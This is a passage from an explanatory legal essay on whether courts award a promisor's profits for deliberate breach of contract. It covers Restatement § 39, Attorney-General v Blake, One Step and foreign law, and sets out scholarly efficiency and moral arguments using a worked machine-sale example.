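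Justice Thomas, who dissented with Justices Scalia and Alito on this point, regarded the dispute as essentially contractual. He agreed that Nebraska's breach was knowing but not deliberate, and would have refused disgorgement. Scalia added that modern Restatements often set out what their drafters want the law to be, and that § 39 had little if any support in decided cases. *Laurin* and *Dib* provide some support, but they are scattered decisions on particular subjects, and Kull had acknowledged that the general rule was new.

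The decision's value to a private promisee is uncertain. Smith, in *The Supreme Court's New Equity*, reads the majority as treating the case as a contract dispute in which Nebraska's conduct made other remedies inadequate. That reasoning could apply to a company as easily as to a state. But the majority also relied heavily on the compact's status as federal law and on the Court's special powers in suits between states, neither of which applies to a dispute over a machine.

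### Reception in other courts

Two federal appeal courts refused to order disgorgement for breach of contract well before the Institute published § 39. Parisi and colleagues cite *Burger King Corp. v. Mason* (1983), where the court treated disgorgement under Florida law as a remedy for trademark infringement but not for breach of contract. In *US Naval Institute v. Charter Communications* (1991), another court reasoned that awarding profits far above the plaintiff's loss would tend to be punitive unless the defendant had also committed a tort. Neither decision settles the question. Three years after *Burger King*, a Florida state court awarded the seller's profit in *May v. Muroff*, although courts have long treated land as a special case because each plot is unique.

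A Rhode Island decision is more directly opposed to § 39. In *George v. George F. Berkander, Inc.* (1961), the defendant was allowed to use a process for encasing small objects in plastic as long as it did not sell them in Rhode Island, but it deliberately sold them there. The plaintiff could not prove any lost profits, and the state's supreme court refused to award the defendant's profits instead. Damages were inadequate for the same reason in *Dib*, but the New York court let the plaintiff take the profit. Hayward argues that Rhode Island could still adopt § 39.

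Colorado has gone further than the Restatement. In *EarthInfo v. Hydrosphere* (1995), the defendant had stopped paying royalties until the parties clarified what it owed. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the breach justified rescission, which cancels the contract, and allowed disgorgement because the breach was "intentional or substantial". Under that test, a promisor could lose its profit from a serious breach that it never intended. The test also does not require damages to be inadequate, as § 39 does. That requirement would have been a serious obstacle in *EarthInfo*, because damages can ordinarily replace unpaid royalties. A Colorado appeal court repeated the "intentional or substantial" test in *Watson v. Cal-Three* (2011).

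Federal trial judges applying state law have since disagreed about whether the remedy is available. In Pennsylvania, a bankruptcy court in 2014 and a district court in 2015 accepted that state law allows disgorgement for opportunistic breach. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2015), a judge in North Carolina rejected a claim to profits because the plaintiff could not produce a North Carolina decision supporting it. In *Phillips v. State Farm* (2019), a judge in Arizona refused to apply § 39 for much the same reason and quoted Thomas's remark about the "sheer novelty" of the remedy.

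The judges refused because they found no decision by the state's own courts adopting § 39, so their refusals are little evidence of whether it is a good rule. For a promisee, though, the practical effect is the same as if they had rejected the rule on its merits.

Powers (2018) argues in *Paying for What You Get* that § 39 can give a promisee too much if the breach meets its conditions and too little if it does not. The car dealer who collects $6,000 for a loss of $400 illustrates the first complaint. The second would apply if the seller in *Laurin* had dug up the gravel because it had carelessly misread the contract. The buyer's land would be in the same condition and the seller would have the same $6,480, but § 39 would give the buyer no claim to the money.

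## The English rule in Attorney General v Blake and its later limits

The English rule comes from one decision, the House of Lords' *Attorney-General v Blake* (2000), and England has no equivalent of § 39. George Blake joined the British intelligence services in 1944 and undertook not to divulge official information gained through his work, "either in the press or in book form", during or after his employment. From 1951 he spied for the Soviet Union. He pleaded guilty in 1961 and received a 42-year sentence, but escaped from prison in 1966 and settled in Moscow.

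In May 1989, Blake signed a contract with the publisher Jonathan Cape for his autobiography, with advances of £150,000. He did not ask the Crown for clearance. Cape paid him about £60,000, which could not be recovered, and still owed him about £90,000, which the Crown sought. But by 1989 the information in the book was no longer secret, disclosing it did not damage the public interest, and the Crown had no financial loss to claim.

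At trial the Crown argued only that Blake had broken a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that trustees and some others owe. It lost because a former officer's duty covered only information that was still confidential. The Court of Appeal froze the royalties on the ground that a criminal should not profit from his crime. It also suggested that the Crown might claim Blake's profits from his breach of contract, but the Attorney General did not argue the point until the House of Lords invited him to. All five Law Lords thought the freezing order wrong because it amounted to confiscation, which the courts could not order without Parliament's authority. Blake would therefore be entitled to the royalties unless the Crown could claim them for breach of contract.

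### How Lord Nicholls reached an account of profits

Lord Nicholls began with property law, under which a trespasser who uses someone's land without harming it must still pay a reasonable price for the use. Lord Halsbury had made the same point in 1900, saying that a person who takes someone's chair and keeps it for a year cannot reduce the damages by showing that the owner seldom sat in it. But infringers of patents and trade marks have to give up their whole profit. Lord Nicholls could find no principle to explain the difference, and the House of Lords put it down to an accident of history.

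Lord Nicholls relied on *Wrotham Park* to move from property to contract. He approved of the fee that the developer in that case had to pay for breaking the covenant, because he did not see why violating a contractual right should lead to a weaker remedy than violating a property right. He preferred the decision to *Surrey County Council v Bredero Homes* (1993), in which a council had sold land on terms that limited the developer to an existing planning permission. The council wanted the developer to pay if it later obtained permission for more houses. The developer built the extra houses without paying, and the Court of Appeal left the council with damages of £2.

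A fee is still much less than the whole profit. To justify taking all of it, Lord Nicholls pointed to decisions that had stripped promisors of their profits under some other name. A person who sells the same land twice must give the first buyer the profit on the second sale, because English law treats the seller as holding the land partly on trust for that buyer. In 1912, the Privy Council made a railway company account for its earnings from sending commercial messages over a telegraph wire that it had promised not to use for its own business. In 1951, a court awarded damages that took away a man's profit from selling a new car on the black market. Lord Nicholls thought that courts should do this openly. He also noted that someone who leaks a secret in breach of a non-disclosure agreement may have to give up the profit for breach of confidence, and called it "sophistry" to refuse the same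 order for breach of the agreement itself.

Lord Nicholls's last comparison was with specific performance. He reasoned that the interest that leads a court to order performance can also make it just to deny the promisor any gain from the breach. This comparison helps to identify the promisees for whom damages are inadequate, but it does not explain why they should receive the promisor's profit. An order to perform gives the promisee what it was promised, whereas nobody had promised the Crown a share of Blake's royalties. The double sale of land is a closer precedent, since the first buyer was entitled to the land that produced the profit.

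### The legitimate-interest test

Lord Nicholls declined to set fixed rules. A court may order an account of profits only in exceptional cases, when damages, specific performance and an injunction are all inadequate. It should consider the subject of the contract, the purpose of the broken term, how the breach came about, its consequences and the circumstances in which the promisee seeks relief. As a general guide, it should ask whether the promisee had a legitimate interest in preventing the promisor's profit-making activity and therefore in depriving the promisor of the profit.

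Lord Nicholls agreed with the Court of Appeal that none of three facts is enough by itself to justify an account of profits: that the breach was "cynical and deliberate", that it allowed the promisor to make a more profitable contract elsewhere, and that the new contract left the promisor unable to perform the old one. All three are true of the manufacturer who delivers the buyer's machine to a third party for 130.

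If the machine were one of a kind, the first buyer would have a good claim under § 39. In England, the buyer would also have to persuade the court that its interest in stopping the sale was legitimate in Lord Nicholls's sense and that the case was exceptional, which an ordinary commercial buyer would struggle to do. Section 39 requires a deliberate breach and normally allows the claim if its other conditions are also met, whereas Lord Nicholls in *Blake* treated deliberate breach as one relevant circumstance among several and did not require it.

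Lord Nicholls also rejected two categories that the Court of Appeal had proposed. One covered "skimped" performance, in which the promisor saves money by doing less than it promised. He thought ordinary damages could deal with such cases. A shopkeeper who supplies cheaper goods than the customer ordered must refund the difference in price, even if the goods served their purpose. Lord Nicholls saw room for the same approach to services. On that view, the city that paid for more firefighters than it received would recover its overpayment, regardless of what the fire service had saved or whether it had acted deliberately.

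The other category covered a promisor who profits by doing what it promised not to do. Blake fit this category, but Lord Nicholls considered it too wide because it would include nearly every broken promise not to do something.

Blake's case was exceptional because of the nature of the service he had joined. Its members have to trust one another in dangerous work, and informers have to trust them. Lord Nicholls thought that an absolute rule against disclosure, visible to everyone, served to protect this trust, and that no member should have a financial incentive to break the rule. He described Blake's undertaking as closely akin to a fiduciary obligation, for which an account of profits is a standard remedy. The House therefore declared the Attorney General entitled to a sum equal to whatever Cape owed Blake.

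Lord Nicholls did not say which interests in preventing a breach are legitimate, and anyone who buys a promise of restraint has some interest in seeing it kept. The facts suggest a narrow reading, in which the test covers promises that resemble duties of loyalty. Lord Steyn, who agreed with the result, gave that reading some support by calling Blake's position very similar to a fiduciary's. The government's lawyer had offered the House a tighter rule with four conditions: a promise not to do something, a profit made by doing it, an interest beyond money, and an injunction or order to perform that would be ineffective. Lord Steyn found that Blake's case met all four but did not adopt them as the rule. He wanted judges to work out the exceptions "on the anvil of concrete cases", so businesses had to wait for later decisions to learn what the exceptions were.

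### Lord Hobhouse's dissent

Lord Hobhouse denied that a new remedy was needed. He agreed that *Wrotham Park* was right and *Bredero* wrong, but he explained the *Wrotham Park* fee as compensation. The landowners had a right to refuse consent, the developer had in effect forced them to sell it, and they had lost the price they could have charged. Compensation could therefore be awarded even when the promisee's property had not fallen in value. The majority's order went further, because it gave the Crown everything Cape owed Blake rather than a reasonable price for permission to publish. Lord Hobhouse would have awarded nothing, because he thought that by 1989 the information was no longer secret and the undertaking therefore had no value to the Crown.

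His measure, the price of permission, is hard to apply to a promise that the promisee would never have sold. A spy agency that licensed memoirs for a fee would no longer have the absolute rule against disclosure that Lord Nicholls considered essential. That price is therefore a poor measure of what the Crown lost, and the majority had some reason to look for another.

Lord Hobhouse's point about timing was stronger. The government knew about the book before it came out, and a court would probably have stopped publication if the Crown had asked. Lord Nicholls had partly justified the new remedy with the example of a secret that gets out before the promisee can reach a court, but Blake's case was different. Lord Nicholls recorded that the government learned of the book only when its publication was announced, but he did not discuss why it then failed to act. On Lord Hobhouse's account, the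 Crown sued because it had discovered how large the royalties were. Kull later thought the danger of promisees deliberately waiting for a larger sum was unrealistic, and the Crown may not have planned to do so, but the order put it in the same position as a promisee who had.

Lord Hobhouse also regarded the order as a punishment for Blake's old crimes. He warned that the consequences would be "very far reaching and disruptive" if courts extended the remedy to commercial contracts. Lord Nicholls had already addressed this concern, saying that a remedy confined to exceptional cases need not disturb settled expectations. The effect on commercial contracts would depend on how later judges understood "exceptional".

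### Petrol prices and Jimi Hendrix

The first important commercial case came a year later. In *Esso Petroleum v Niad* (2001), a filling station had joined Esso's Pricewatch scheme, which gave it financial support in return for charging the prices Esso set. It repeatedly charged more. Esso could not realistically show how many sales it had lost because one station was too expensive, yet the scheme depended on every station keeping to the agreed prices. The High Court judge, Sir Andrew Morritt, held that Esso could claim the station's profits. A promise about petrol prices is very different from an intelligence officer's duty of secrecy, so if this case was exceptional, many others might be too. However, *Niad* remains one of the few cases in which a commercial claimant has won a claim to the whole profit under *Blake*.

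More often, claimants asked for part of the profit in the form of a release fee. The leading example was *Experience Hendrix v PPX* (2003), which Lord Reed recounts in a later judgment published by The National Archives. PPX owned the copyright in recordings on which Jimi Hendrix had played before he was famous. It had agreed with his estate to license some of them in return for royalties and not to license others, but it licensed the others anyway. The estate's lawyer admitted that he had no evidence of financial loss and did not expect to find any.

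The trial judge ordered PPX to stop breaching the contract but awarded nothing for past breaches. The Court of Appeal awarded the claimant a reasonable fee for the licences PPX had granted in breach. Lord Justice Peter Gibson reasoned that PPX had broken the contract deliberately for its own reward, that the claimant would have had difficulty proving a loss, and that the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the profit-making. But the court found the case not exceptional enough for an account of profits.

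These reasons made a release fee look like a milder version of the order against Blake. Lawyers began to place the two remedies on one scale, with a fee for bad conduct and the whole profit for worse conduct. Claimants began to treat the fee as an option whenever their losses were hard to prove. A promisee that could not meet the test in *Blake* could still use Lord Nicholls's reasoning to obtain a share of the profit.

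### One Step and the end of the sliding scale

The UK Supreme Court rejected that approach in *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018). Karen Morris-Garner had founded a business that supported young people leaving care. In December 2006 she sold her remaining half to her business partners for £3.15 million, and she and the second defendant, who had managed the business with her, promised not to compete with it for three years. She had already set up a rival company, Positive Living, that July. It began trading in August 2007, and by early 2008 One Step's business had declined significantly. In September 2010 the two women sold Positive Living for £12.8 million.

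One Step first claimed an account of profits, then a release fee, then compensation. Its expert put its losses at between £3.4 million and £4.6 million. The gap between those losses and the £12.8 million shows why a claimant might want a remedy based on gain, although not all of the £12.8 million was profit from the breach, because the promises had expired nine months before the sale. The trial judge allowed One Step to choose between a release fee and ordinary damages, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

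The Supreme Court sent the case back for an assessment of One Step's actual loss. Lord Reed, with whom three of the other four justices agreed, held that damages for breach of contract are not a matter of choice or discretion and do not increase because the breach was deliberate. Lost profits and goodwill are hard to measure, but courts regularly estimate them. A claimant with a purely economic interest who cannot establish any loss should receive only nominal damages.

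Negotiating damages remain available where the breached right is itself a valuable asset, such as a right to control the use of land, intellectual property or confidential information. Someone who ignores such a right takes something the owner could have charged for, so the fee the owner could have charged measures a real loss. Lord Reed could support the award in *Experience Hendrix* on this basis, though not all the reasons given for it. A promise not to compete is different, because if the promisee has lost no profit or goodwill to the competition, it is difficult to see what else it has lost. The distinction is hard to draw, since a business can also charge for releasing someone from such a promise. *The Damage in Negotiating Damages* calls Lord Reed's paragraph setting out the test difficult to unravel.

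In the machine example, the decision makes damages of 115 unlikely, because the buyer's interest is economic and 100 covers it. A buyer that already owned the machine when the seller handed it to the third party could rely on property rules. A buyer that sued while a court could still have ordered delivery might receive damages in place of that order, and the court could calculate them as a release fee. Otherwise, an English court has few options between compensating the buyer's loss and, in an exceptional case, awarding the buyer the seller's entire profit.

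*One Step* did not overrule *Blake*. Lord Reed said that the soundness of *Blake* was not in issue, and he accepted that a court may order an account of profits in exceptional circumstances. But he undermined much of Lord Nicholls's reasoning. In his view, a trespasser's payment compensates the owner for the lost opportunity to charge for use of the property. Fiduciaries give up their profits because they owe unqualified loyalty, which the parties to an ordinary contract do not owe each other.

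The parties in *Wrotham Park* had no contract with each other. The owners were enforcing a covenant attached to the land, and the judge used a power under an 1858 statute to award damages in place of an injunction. He had evidence that landowners in their position commonly demanded a third or a half of the development value, but he awarded five per cent of the profit as "the most that is fair", after noting that the owners had not protested when the land was sold for housing. Such an adjustment makes sense when a court is deciding what would fairly replace an injunction it has refused, but it is a poor guide to damages that a claimant receives as of right.

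Lord Sumption, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, was less critical of *Blake*. He explained it by the government's interest in secrecy, which was not financial. If the government could have recovered only its financial loss once it was too late for an injunction, its rights against Blake would have been worthless. This explanation is a better foundation than the comparison with *Wrotham Park*, and it confines the remedy to promises that protect something other than money. *Niad* would be hard to fit within that limit, because Esso wanted low prices at every station to sell more petrol.

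### Canada, Singapore and Australia

The Supreme Court of Canada has adopted Lord Nicholls's test and applied it strictly. Gamblers brought a proposed class action against the Atlantic Lottery Corporation over its video lottery terminals. They alleged that the corporation had deceptively designed the terminals to be addictive, although it owed them safe games. According to *A Long Waive Goodbye*, a note on the case by the law firm MLT Aikins, they claimed only the corporation's profits, which they put at $60–90 million a year, and not their own losses.

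In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Atlantic Lottery Corporation Inc. v. Babstock* (2020), five judges stopped the claim before trial. Justice Brown, for the majority, accepted that disgorgement is possible in exceptional cases. According to the law firm Siskinds, he required that other remedies be inadequate and that the claimant have a legitimate interest in preventing the defendant's profit-making. The other four judges would have let the claim proceed for breach of contract alone, because they considered disgorgement available even though it did not compensate for a loss.

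He then distinguished a loss that nobody can calculate from one that the claimant lacks the evidence to prove. Other remedies are inadequate if the loss is "impossible to calculate" or, in another phrase quoted in Lawson Lundell's *You Don't Have to Cough It Up*, if the claimant's interest in performance "is not reflected by a purely economic measure". They are not inadequate merely because the loss is difficult or inconvenient to prove. The gamblers could have claimed the money they lost, so the majority saw their claim to profits as a way to avoid proving that loss.

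The distinction between a loss that cannot be calculated and one that is only hard to prove would cause difficulty for a claimant like the one in *Dib*, the New York case about a promise not to compete. A Canadian court would have to decide which kind of loss the claimant had suffered, and Lord Reed would have told the judge to make the best estimate possible.

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered release fees in the same year as *One Step*, in *Turf Club Auto Emporium Pte Ltd v Yeo Boong Hua* (2018), a case arising from a joint venture that two groups had formed in 2001. According to Conventus Law (2018), a legal news site, it was the first decision to accept *Wrotham Park* damages in Singapore. *The Turf Club Articulation of Wrotham Park Damages* explains that the court described these damages as an independent head of recovery that compensates the promisee for losing its interest in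 performance. The court calculates them from a hypothetical reasonable bargain, based on the profit the promisor expected rather than the profit it eventually made.

Both courts thus regard the fee as compensation. Lord Reed looks for a valuable asset that the promisee has lost, while the Singapore judges start from the interest in performance, which every promisee has. Their approach could cover more kinds of promise, but it still lets a promisor keep any profit above the hypothetical fee, including all the profit beyond what anyone expected.

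Australian courts have been less receptive to *Blake*. *Hospitality Group v Australian Rugby Union* (2001) concerned a company that had resold match tickets in hospitality packages. The full Federal Court kept to the rule that contract damages compensate for loss, and left any change to the country's highest court.

### Sellers who sell the same thing twice

Israeli law gives the disappointed buyer a much stronger claim. In *Adras v Harlow and Jones* (1988), a seller promised steel to an Israeli buyer but sold part of it to someone else at a higher price. Israel's Supreme Court ordered the seller to hand over the extra profit, relying on a 1979 unjust enrichment statute that applies well beyond contract. Under *Blake*, a more profitable sale elsewhere is not enough to justify such an order. The buyer would also have difficulty under § 39, since steel is usually easy to replace.

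German law reaches a similar result for specific things through section 285 of the Civil Code. The section applies when a party can no longer perform and has received something in place of what it owed, such as insurance money for a house that has burned down. The other party may claim the replacement. German courts apply the section to the price that a seller receives from a second buyer, even if it exceeds the market value. The claim does not depend on whether the seller acted deliberately or whether the case is exceptional.

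In Germany, the manufacturer that sold a unique machine to a third party for 130 would therefore owe the first buyer the 130 and keep the 90 that the buyer had paid. The German rule does not ordinarily help a buyer of standard goods, because the seller can still obtain and deliver others. Lord Nicholls treated it as settled that English law makes a seller of land surrender the profit of a second sale, and the German rule also covers unique goods such as machines and paintings.

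## The case for taking the profit of deliberate breach more widely

In *Adras*, the Israeli court took a seller's extra profit on steel, which the seller would probably have kept under § 39 and *Blake*. Several scholars think other courts should take the profit of deliberate breach as readily. They argue from what the promisee owns, the morality of promising, or how each remedy affects the parties' behaviour.

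### Performance as something the promisee owns

In *The Efficient Breach Fallacy* (1989), the Israeli legal scholar Daniel Friedmann compared breach with taking someone's property. If a man takes his neighbour's horse and sells it for more than it is worth, the neighbour can claim the whole price. The taker cannot pay the horse's ordinary value and keep the difference, even if the new owner has a better use for it. Friedmann argued that a right to performance deserves the same respect. The manufacturer who delivers the machine to a third party has disposed of something that belonged to the buyer, so the profit belongs to the buyer too. Lionel Smith, a Canadian scholar of restitution, drew a similar comparison in 1994.

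The 130 came from the third party, not from the buyer, which is an obvious objection to awarding it to the buyer. Lionel Smith, in *The Province of the Law of Restitution*, separates claims based on unjust enrichment from claims based on a wrong, such as breach of fiduciary duty. A claimant who relies on a wrong can demand the gain it produced, whoever paid it. This helps the buyer only if breach of contract is a wrong of that kind.

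What the buyer owned also matters. On a view that goes back to Kant, a promisee acquires a right to the promisor's act, not to the thing the promisor will deliver. On this view, the buyer had a right to delivery, but the seller still owned the machine that earned the 130. *A Corrective Justice Account of Disgorgement for Breach of Contract* (2016) rejects two leading attempts to derive the promisee's claim to the profit from its contractual right.

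Andrew Botterell makes one of those attempts in *Contractual Performance, Corrective Justice, and Disgorgement for Breach of Contract* (2010), where he argues that the difficulty disappears on a closer look at what performance involves. He thinks the Australian court decided the rugby ticket case wrongly. The tickets carried an express condition against resale for profit, so in his view the company had sold something that belonged to the rugby union. This reasoning is most persuasive when the promisor profits by doing what it promised not to do. It is less convincing in the case of the machine, because the seller promised to deliver it and said nothing about other buyers.

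*A Corrective Justice Account of Disgorgement for Breach of Contract* instead justifies the remedy by analogy with fiduciaries, who must give up unauthorised profits. That would explain *Blake* but offers little support for a wider rule, since most contracting parties do not owe each other a fiduciary's loyalty.

The property argument is more attractive where a promisor saves money at the promisee's expense but causes no measurable loss. In *Tito v. Waddell (No 2)* (1977), islanders had allowed a company to mine their land in return for a promise to replant it, but the company did not replant. The islanders had moved away and the work would have made little difference to the land's value, so the English judge refused to award them what the company had saved. On Friedmann's approach, the islanders had already given their side of the exchange by allowing the mining, and the company kept that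 benefit without doing the replanting it had promised in return.

Seana Shiffrin, who rejected the dual performance hypothesis, argues from the morality of promising. According to Parisi and colleagues' summary of *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), she holds that a contract creates both a legal and a moral obligation to perform, so a legal rule that lets the seller pay 100 instead of performing encourages the seller to do what morality forbids. She accepts that the law may excuse a promisor for mistake or impracticability, because those excuses reflect shared ideas about which risks a person reasonably takes on.

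Shiffrin's premise is a reason to reject a rule that invites breach, but it does not favor disgorgement in particular, because a court could also discourage breach by ordering performance or awarding punitive damages. Roberts (2008), in *Restitutionary Disgorgement as a Moral Compass for Breach of Contract*, addresses disgorgement more directly. She welcomed the draft of § 39 because it would deter conscious wrongdoers from keeping their profits, though she thought it needed further refinement.

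### A fourth interest and a credible promise

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* lists three interests that remedies protect: expectation, reliance and restitution. Melvin Eisenberg, an American contract scholar, adds a fourth in *The Disgorgement Interest in Contract Law*. He defines it as the promisee's interest in making the promisor give up a gain that the breach made possible and that the promisee did not confer. The third party's 130 is such a gain. Eisenberg argues that contract law should protect this interest and already does.

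Steve Thel and Peter Siegelman go further and treat disgorgement as a general explanation of existing contract remedies. The cases offer some support. Parisi and colleagues report that several courts have taken a promisor's profit while calling the award expectation damages. They also cite research by Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar showing that judges use the flexibility in measuring damages to award more when they consider a breach wilful. These decisions show that judges respond to deliberate breach, but not that they generally set damages by the promisor's gain. The refusals to award profits in *Burger King* and *US Naval Institute* are hard to reconcile with Thel and Siegelman's broader claim.

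Thel and Siegelman (2011) also argue, in *You Do Have to Keep Your Promises*, that promisors themselves prefer a remedy that leaves them no profit from breach, because it makes their promises credible and lets them charge more. Suppose a court would award only 92 for a machine worth 100, and the buyer thinks there is a one-in-four chance of breach. The buyer expects to lose 2 on average, so it would pay up to 2 more for a promise it could trust. It would have no such reason to pay more if damages were always 100, but Thel and Siegelman think damages invariably fall short.

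Modern contracts rarely include this commitment, but that is weak evidence that promisors do not want it, because American courts now refuse to enforce penalty clauses. English parties once made such commitments through penal bonds, under which a promisor who failed to perform forfeited a large sum. Courts regularly enforced these bonds from the medieval era to the late seventeenth century, according to *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis* (Brooks, 2006).

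### Letting the promisee choose

Brooks proposes letting the promisee decide whether the promisor performs. The case for expectation damages relies on the seller comparing the machine's value to the buyer with the third party's offer. Brooks argues that the buyer can make the same comparison if it may choose between delivery and the amount the seller would gain by selling elsewhere.

If the third party offers 130, the buyer takes the money because it values the machine at only 100. If the offer is 95, the buyer insists on delivery. In both cases the machine goes to the person who values it most, as it would under expectation damages, but the buyer receives the extra 30 when the offer is 130.

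This result depends on the size of the payment. In 1979, the law professor Alan Schwartz had proposed letting promisees choose between performance and expectation damages. Under that rule, the buyer would receive either a machine worth 100 or 100 in cash, so it would have no reason to care about the third party's offer.

Efficiency does not require the buyer to receive the full 130, however, because any payment above 100 would persuade it to give up the machine. Brooks accepts this and says that the moral appeal of his proposal comes from who holds the right to choose, not from the amount. He agrees with the legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib that a wrongful gain does not automatically belong to the promisee. In a later defence, he adds that simply moving the choice from promisor to promisee would not be ethically ideal either. He aims to show that efficiency does not require the law to give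 the promisor a right to perform or pay.

Holmes offers unexpected support for this view. Brooks points out that Holmes described the duty to keep a contract from the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about consequences. In a 1928 letter, Holmes denied that a person promises to pay damages in contract any more than in tort. A seller can always break its promise and accept the consequences, but that does not give it a right to do so.

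Jody Kraus, in *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis*, rejects both the moral objection behind the proposal and the claim that it is as efficient as expectation damages. He expects it to be less efficient. One practical reason to doubt the proposal is that the buyer may not know about the third party's offer, and so may not know that it has a choice to make. The seller knows the offer and can often estimate what the machine is worth to the buyer. Brooks replies that neither side always has better information, and that a wholesale buyer may know the market better than its supplier. He also thinks a court can often establish a seller's costs more easily than a buyer's private valuation.

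*What Efficiency Demands* suggests a simpler version, in which the promisee chooses between disgorgement and expectation damages and needs no right to performance. Section 39 offers this choice when its conditions are met. A seller who sold for 95 would then owe 100, so it would deliver to the buyer instead. The rule prevents that wasteful sale but still gives the seller no financial reason to accept an offer of 130.

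### Four kinds of efficient breach

Parisi and colleagues defend wider disgorgement on the basis of its consequences. They sort breaches into four cases by who breaks the contract and why. The table applies these cases to the machine, which costs 80 to build, has a contract price of 90 and is worth 100 to the buyer. The third party is assumed to value the machine at the 130 it offers, and the cheaper maker is assumed to charge only its costs.

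| Who breaches and why | What changes | Result for that party: perform / breach and pay damages | Value lost if both sides perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, to avoid a loss | Building cost rises to 110 | Loses 20 / loses 10 | 10 |
| Seller, to seek a gain | Third party offers 130 | Gains 10 / gains 40 | 30, unless the buyer resells |
| Buyer, to avoid a loss | Machine's value to the buyer falls to 50 | Loses 40 / loses 10 | 30, unless the buyer resells |
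| Buyer, to seek a gain | Another maker offers the machine for 70 | Gains 10 / gains 20 | 10 |

The usual theory treats all four breaches alike because they are all efficient. But they differ in whether resale can correct the inefficiency if the parties perform anyway. Resale can move a machine to a higher bidder, but it cannot recover an excessive building cost.

Parisi and colleagues treat the right to breach and pay damages as an option, which is worth more if it prevents irreversible losses. A seller's right to breach when costs rise is therefore worth more to the buyer and seller together than its right to breach for a higher bid. Taking the profit from a breach made for gain also need not deter sellers from making contracts, because they can avoid liability by performing. This argument is weaker if a court might mistake an honest dispute about the contract for a deliberate breach.

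A seller's motive for breaching is an imperfect guide to whether the loss is reversible. Suppose the machine's cost of 80 includes 40 for steel, and the price of that steel rises to 70. A seller that has not yet bought the steel would have to spend 110 to build the machine, so it breaches to avoid a loss. A seller that already has the steel could build the machine and earn 10, or sell the steel, pay damages and earn 20. The second seller breaches for gain, yet building the machine would use up resources worth 110 in either case. Disgorgement would discourage the second seller from breaching, even though its breach would prevent the same irreversible waste as the first seller's.

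French-based legal systems draw the line differently. According to Parisi and colleagues, these systems generally order a party to hand over existing property it owes, but award damages when a party breaches an obligation to make something or provide a service. Parisi and colleagues regard this as consistent with their conclusions, but the match is only partial. A manufacturer that abandons an unbuilt machine for a better-paid job would owe damages under the French approach, even though it breached for gain.

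### The search for better offers

A seller can make a higher bid more likely by advertising a machine it has already contracted to sell, calling other customers or hinting that it is open to offers. Neither side has a similar reason to make building costs rise. Parisi and colleagues argue that expectation damages therefore reward sellers for looking for chances to breach.

Some of the seller's search effort is wasteful. If the buyer would have found the third party and resold the machine for 130, the seller's search creates no new value and only diverts the extra 30 from the buyer, yet the seller would spend up to 30 to get it. The search is useful when the buyer would never have found the third party, because it moves the machine to a better use. Disgorgement discourages both kinds of search, because the seller bears the cost and gives up the proceeds.

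Brooks proposes letting the promisor keep enough of the profit to cover its reasonable search costs, up to the value that the new use adds. He cites *Boardman v. Phipps* (1967), in which the House of Lords made a family trust's solicitor give up his unauthorised profits but allowed him payment for finding the opportunity. This solves only part of the problem, because most searches may fail. If each search costs 5 and one in three finds the third party, sellers spend 15 for every 30 of value they create. A seller that could recover only the 5 it spent on the successful search would stop looking.

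Parisi and colleagues themselves say that making promisors share some of the gain could reduce wasteful search. That supports awarding more than ordinary damages, but justifying full disgorgement also requires assuming that sellers' searches seldom create value.

Hidden search also makes it difficult for the parties to price the right to breach. Suppose one seller has a 10 per cent chance of receiving the 130 offer, while another plans to advertise and has a 50 per cent chance. The right to keep the extra 30 is worth 3 to the first seller and 15 to the second. A buyer who cannot tell them apart might ask for a price reduction of 9, the average, which the first seller would refuse. Once the buyer realises that only active searchers accept, it will demand 15, which leaves the second seller with no benefit from the deal.

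The buyer cannot solve this by asking about the seller's plans, since the seller has a reason to play them down and the buyer has no practical way to check. Parisi and colleagues conclude that the parties may leave any windfall to later negotiation or agree in advance to split it. Splitting it again falls short of complete disgorgement.

### Secrets and competition before the contract

Remedies also affect what people reveal before they sign. Parisi and colleagues imagine a homeowner who knows that the outside walls were never properly sealed and will absorb more paint than usual. If the painter must finish the job at any cost, the homeowner has a reason to keep quiet and get a lower price. If the painter may stop and pay damages when costs rise too high, the homeowner risks delay and a lawsuit, and may prefer to disclose the problem and pay more.

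The same can happen in reverse. A painter may know that the city will soon require a different kind of paint, which makes the planned job less valuable. If the homeowner can cancel and pay damages, the painter has more reason to disclose the change. A legal duty to disclose might achieve less, because it is hard to prove afterwards what someone knew.

These benefits come from the right to breach to avoid a loss. Parisi and colleagues think they are smaller when the promisor breaches to make a gain, because a new bidder usually appears after the contract is signed, so there was nothing to reveal at signing. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, whom they cite, argue that someone who breaks one promise for profit is more likely to have behaved badly in ways that nobody noticed, and they would therefore impose higher damages for deliberate breach.

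A right to breach for gain may still increase competition before the contract is made. Suppose the homeowner knows that the neighbours would pay the painter more. If the painter is free to leave and pay damages, the homeowner may offer a higher price at the start to prevent that. A painter who knows of a cheaper rival may also quote a lower price to a customer who could later switch. Parisi and colleagues count this as an advantage of allowing the breach, so it weighs against disgorgement. But it arises only when someone already knows about the alternative, which they consider unusual.

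### Buyers who find a cheaper supplier

The argument for disgorgement is weaker when the buyer breaches. In the last case in the table, a buyer who has not yet paid the 90 can switch to the cheaper maker, pay expectation damages and end with 20. Under disgorgement, the buyer hands over the 20 it saved on the price and ends with 10, the same as if it had performed the contract. The first seller receives 20 without building anything, twice what it would have earned from the work.

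If the buyer instead keeps the contract, the first seller spends an extra 10 on building. Parisi and colleagues regard that cost as an irreversible waste, unlike the misallocation when a seller turns down a higher bidder. On this point, their own reasoning supports letting the buyer leave the contract.

They may overstate the contrast. Unless the contract requires the first seller to build the machine itself, it could buy one from the cheaper maker and deliver that. The seller would earn 20, and no one would waste the extra 10. Subcontracting corrects the problem much as resale does when a higher bidder approaches the seller. Both solutions depend on the promisee learning about the third party, and neither helps once someone has built the machine at the higher cost.

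Parisi and colleagues conclude that a right to breach for gain has fewer advantages than a right to breach to avoid a loss, for buyers as well as sellers. For buyers, their argument is mainly that the right leads to wasteful search and is hard to price. But a buyer's search for a cheaper supplier can save real resources, and it pushes sellers to keep prices down. The telephone customer in the debate on § 39 is such a buyer if she switches to save money. If a rule took her saving, she would have no reason to look for a better price until her contract ended.

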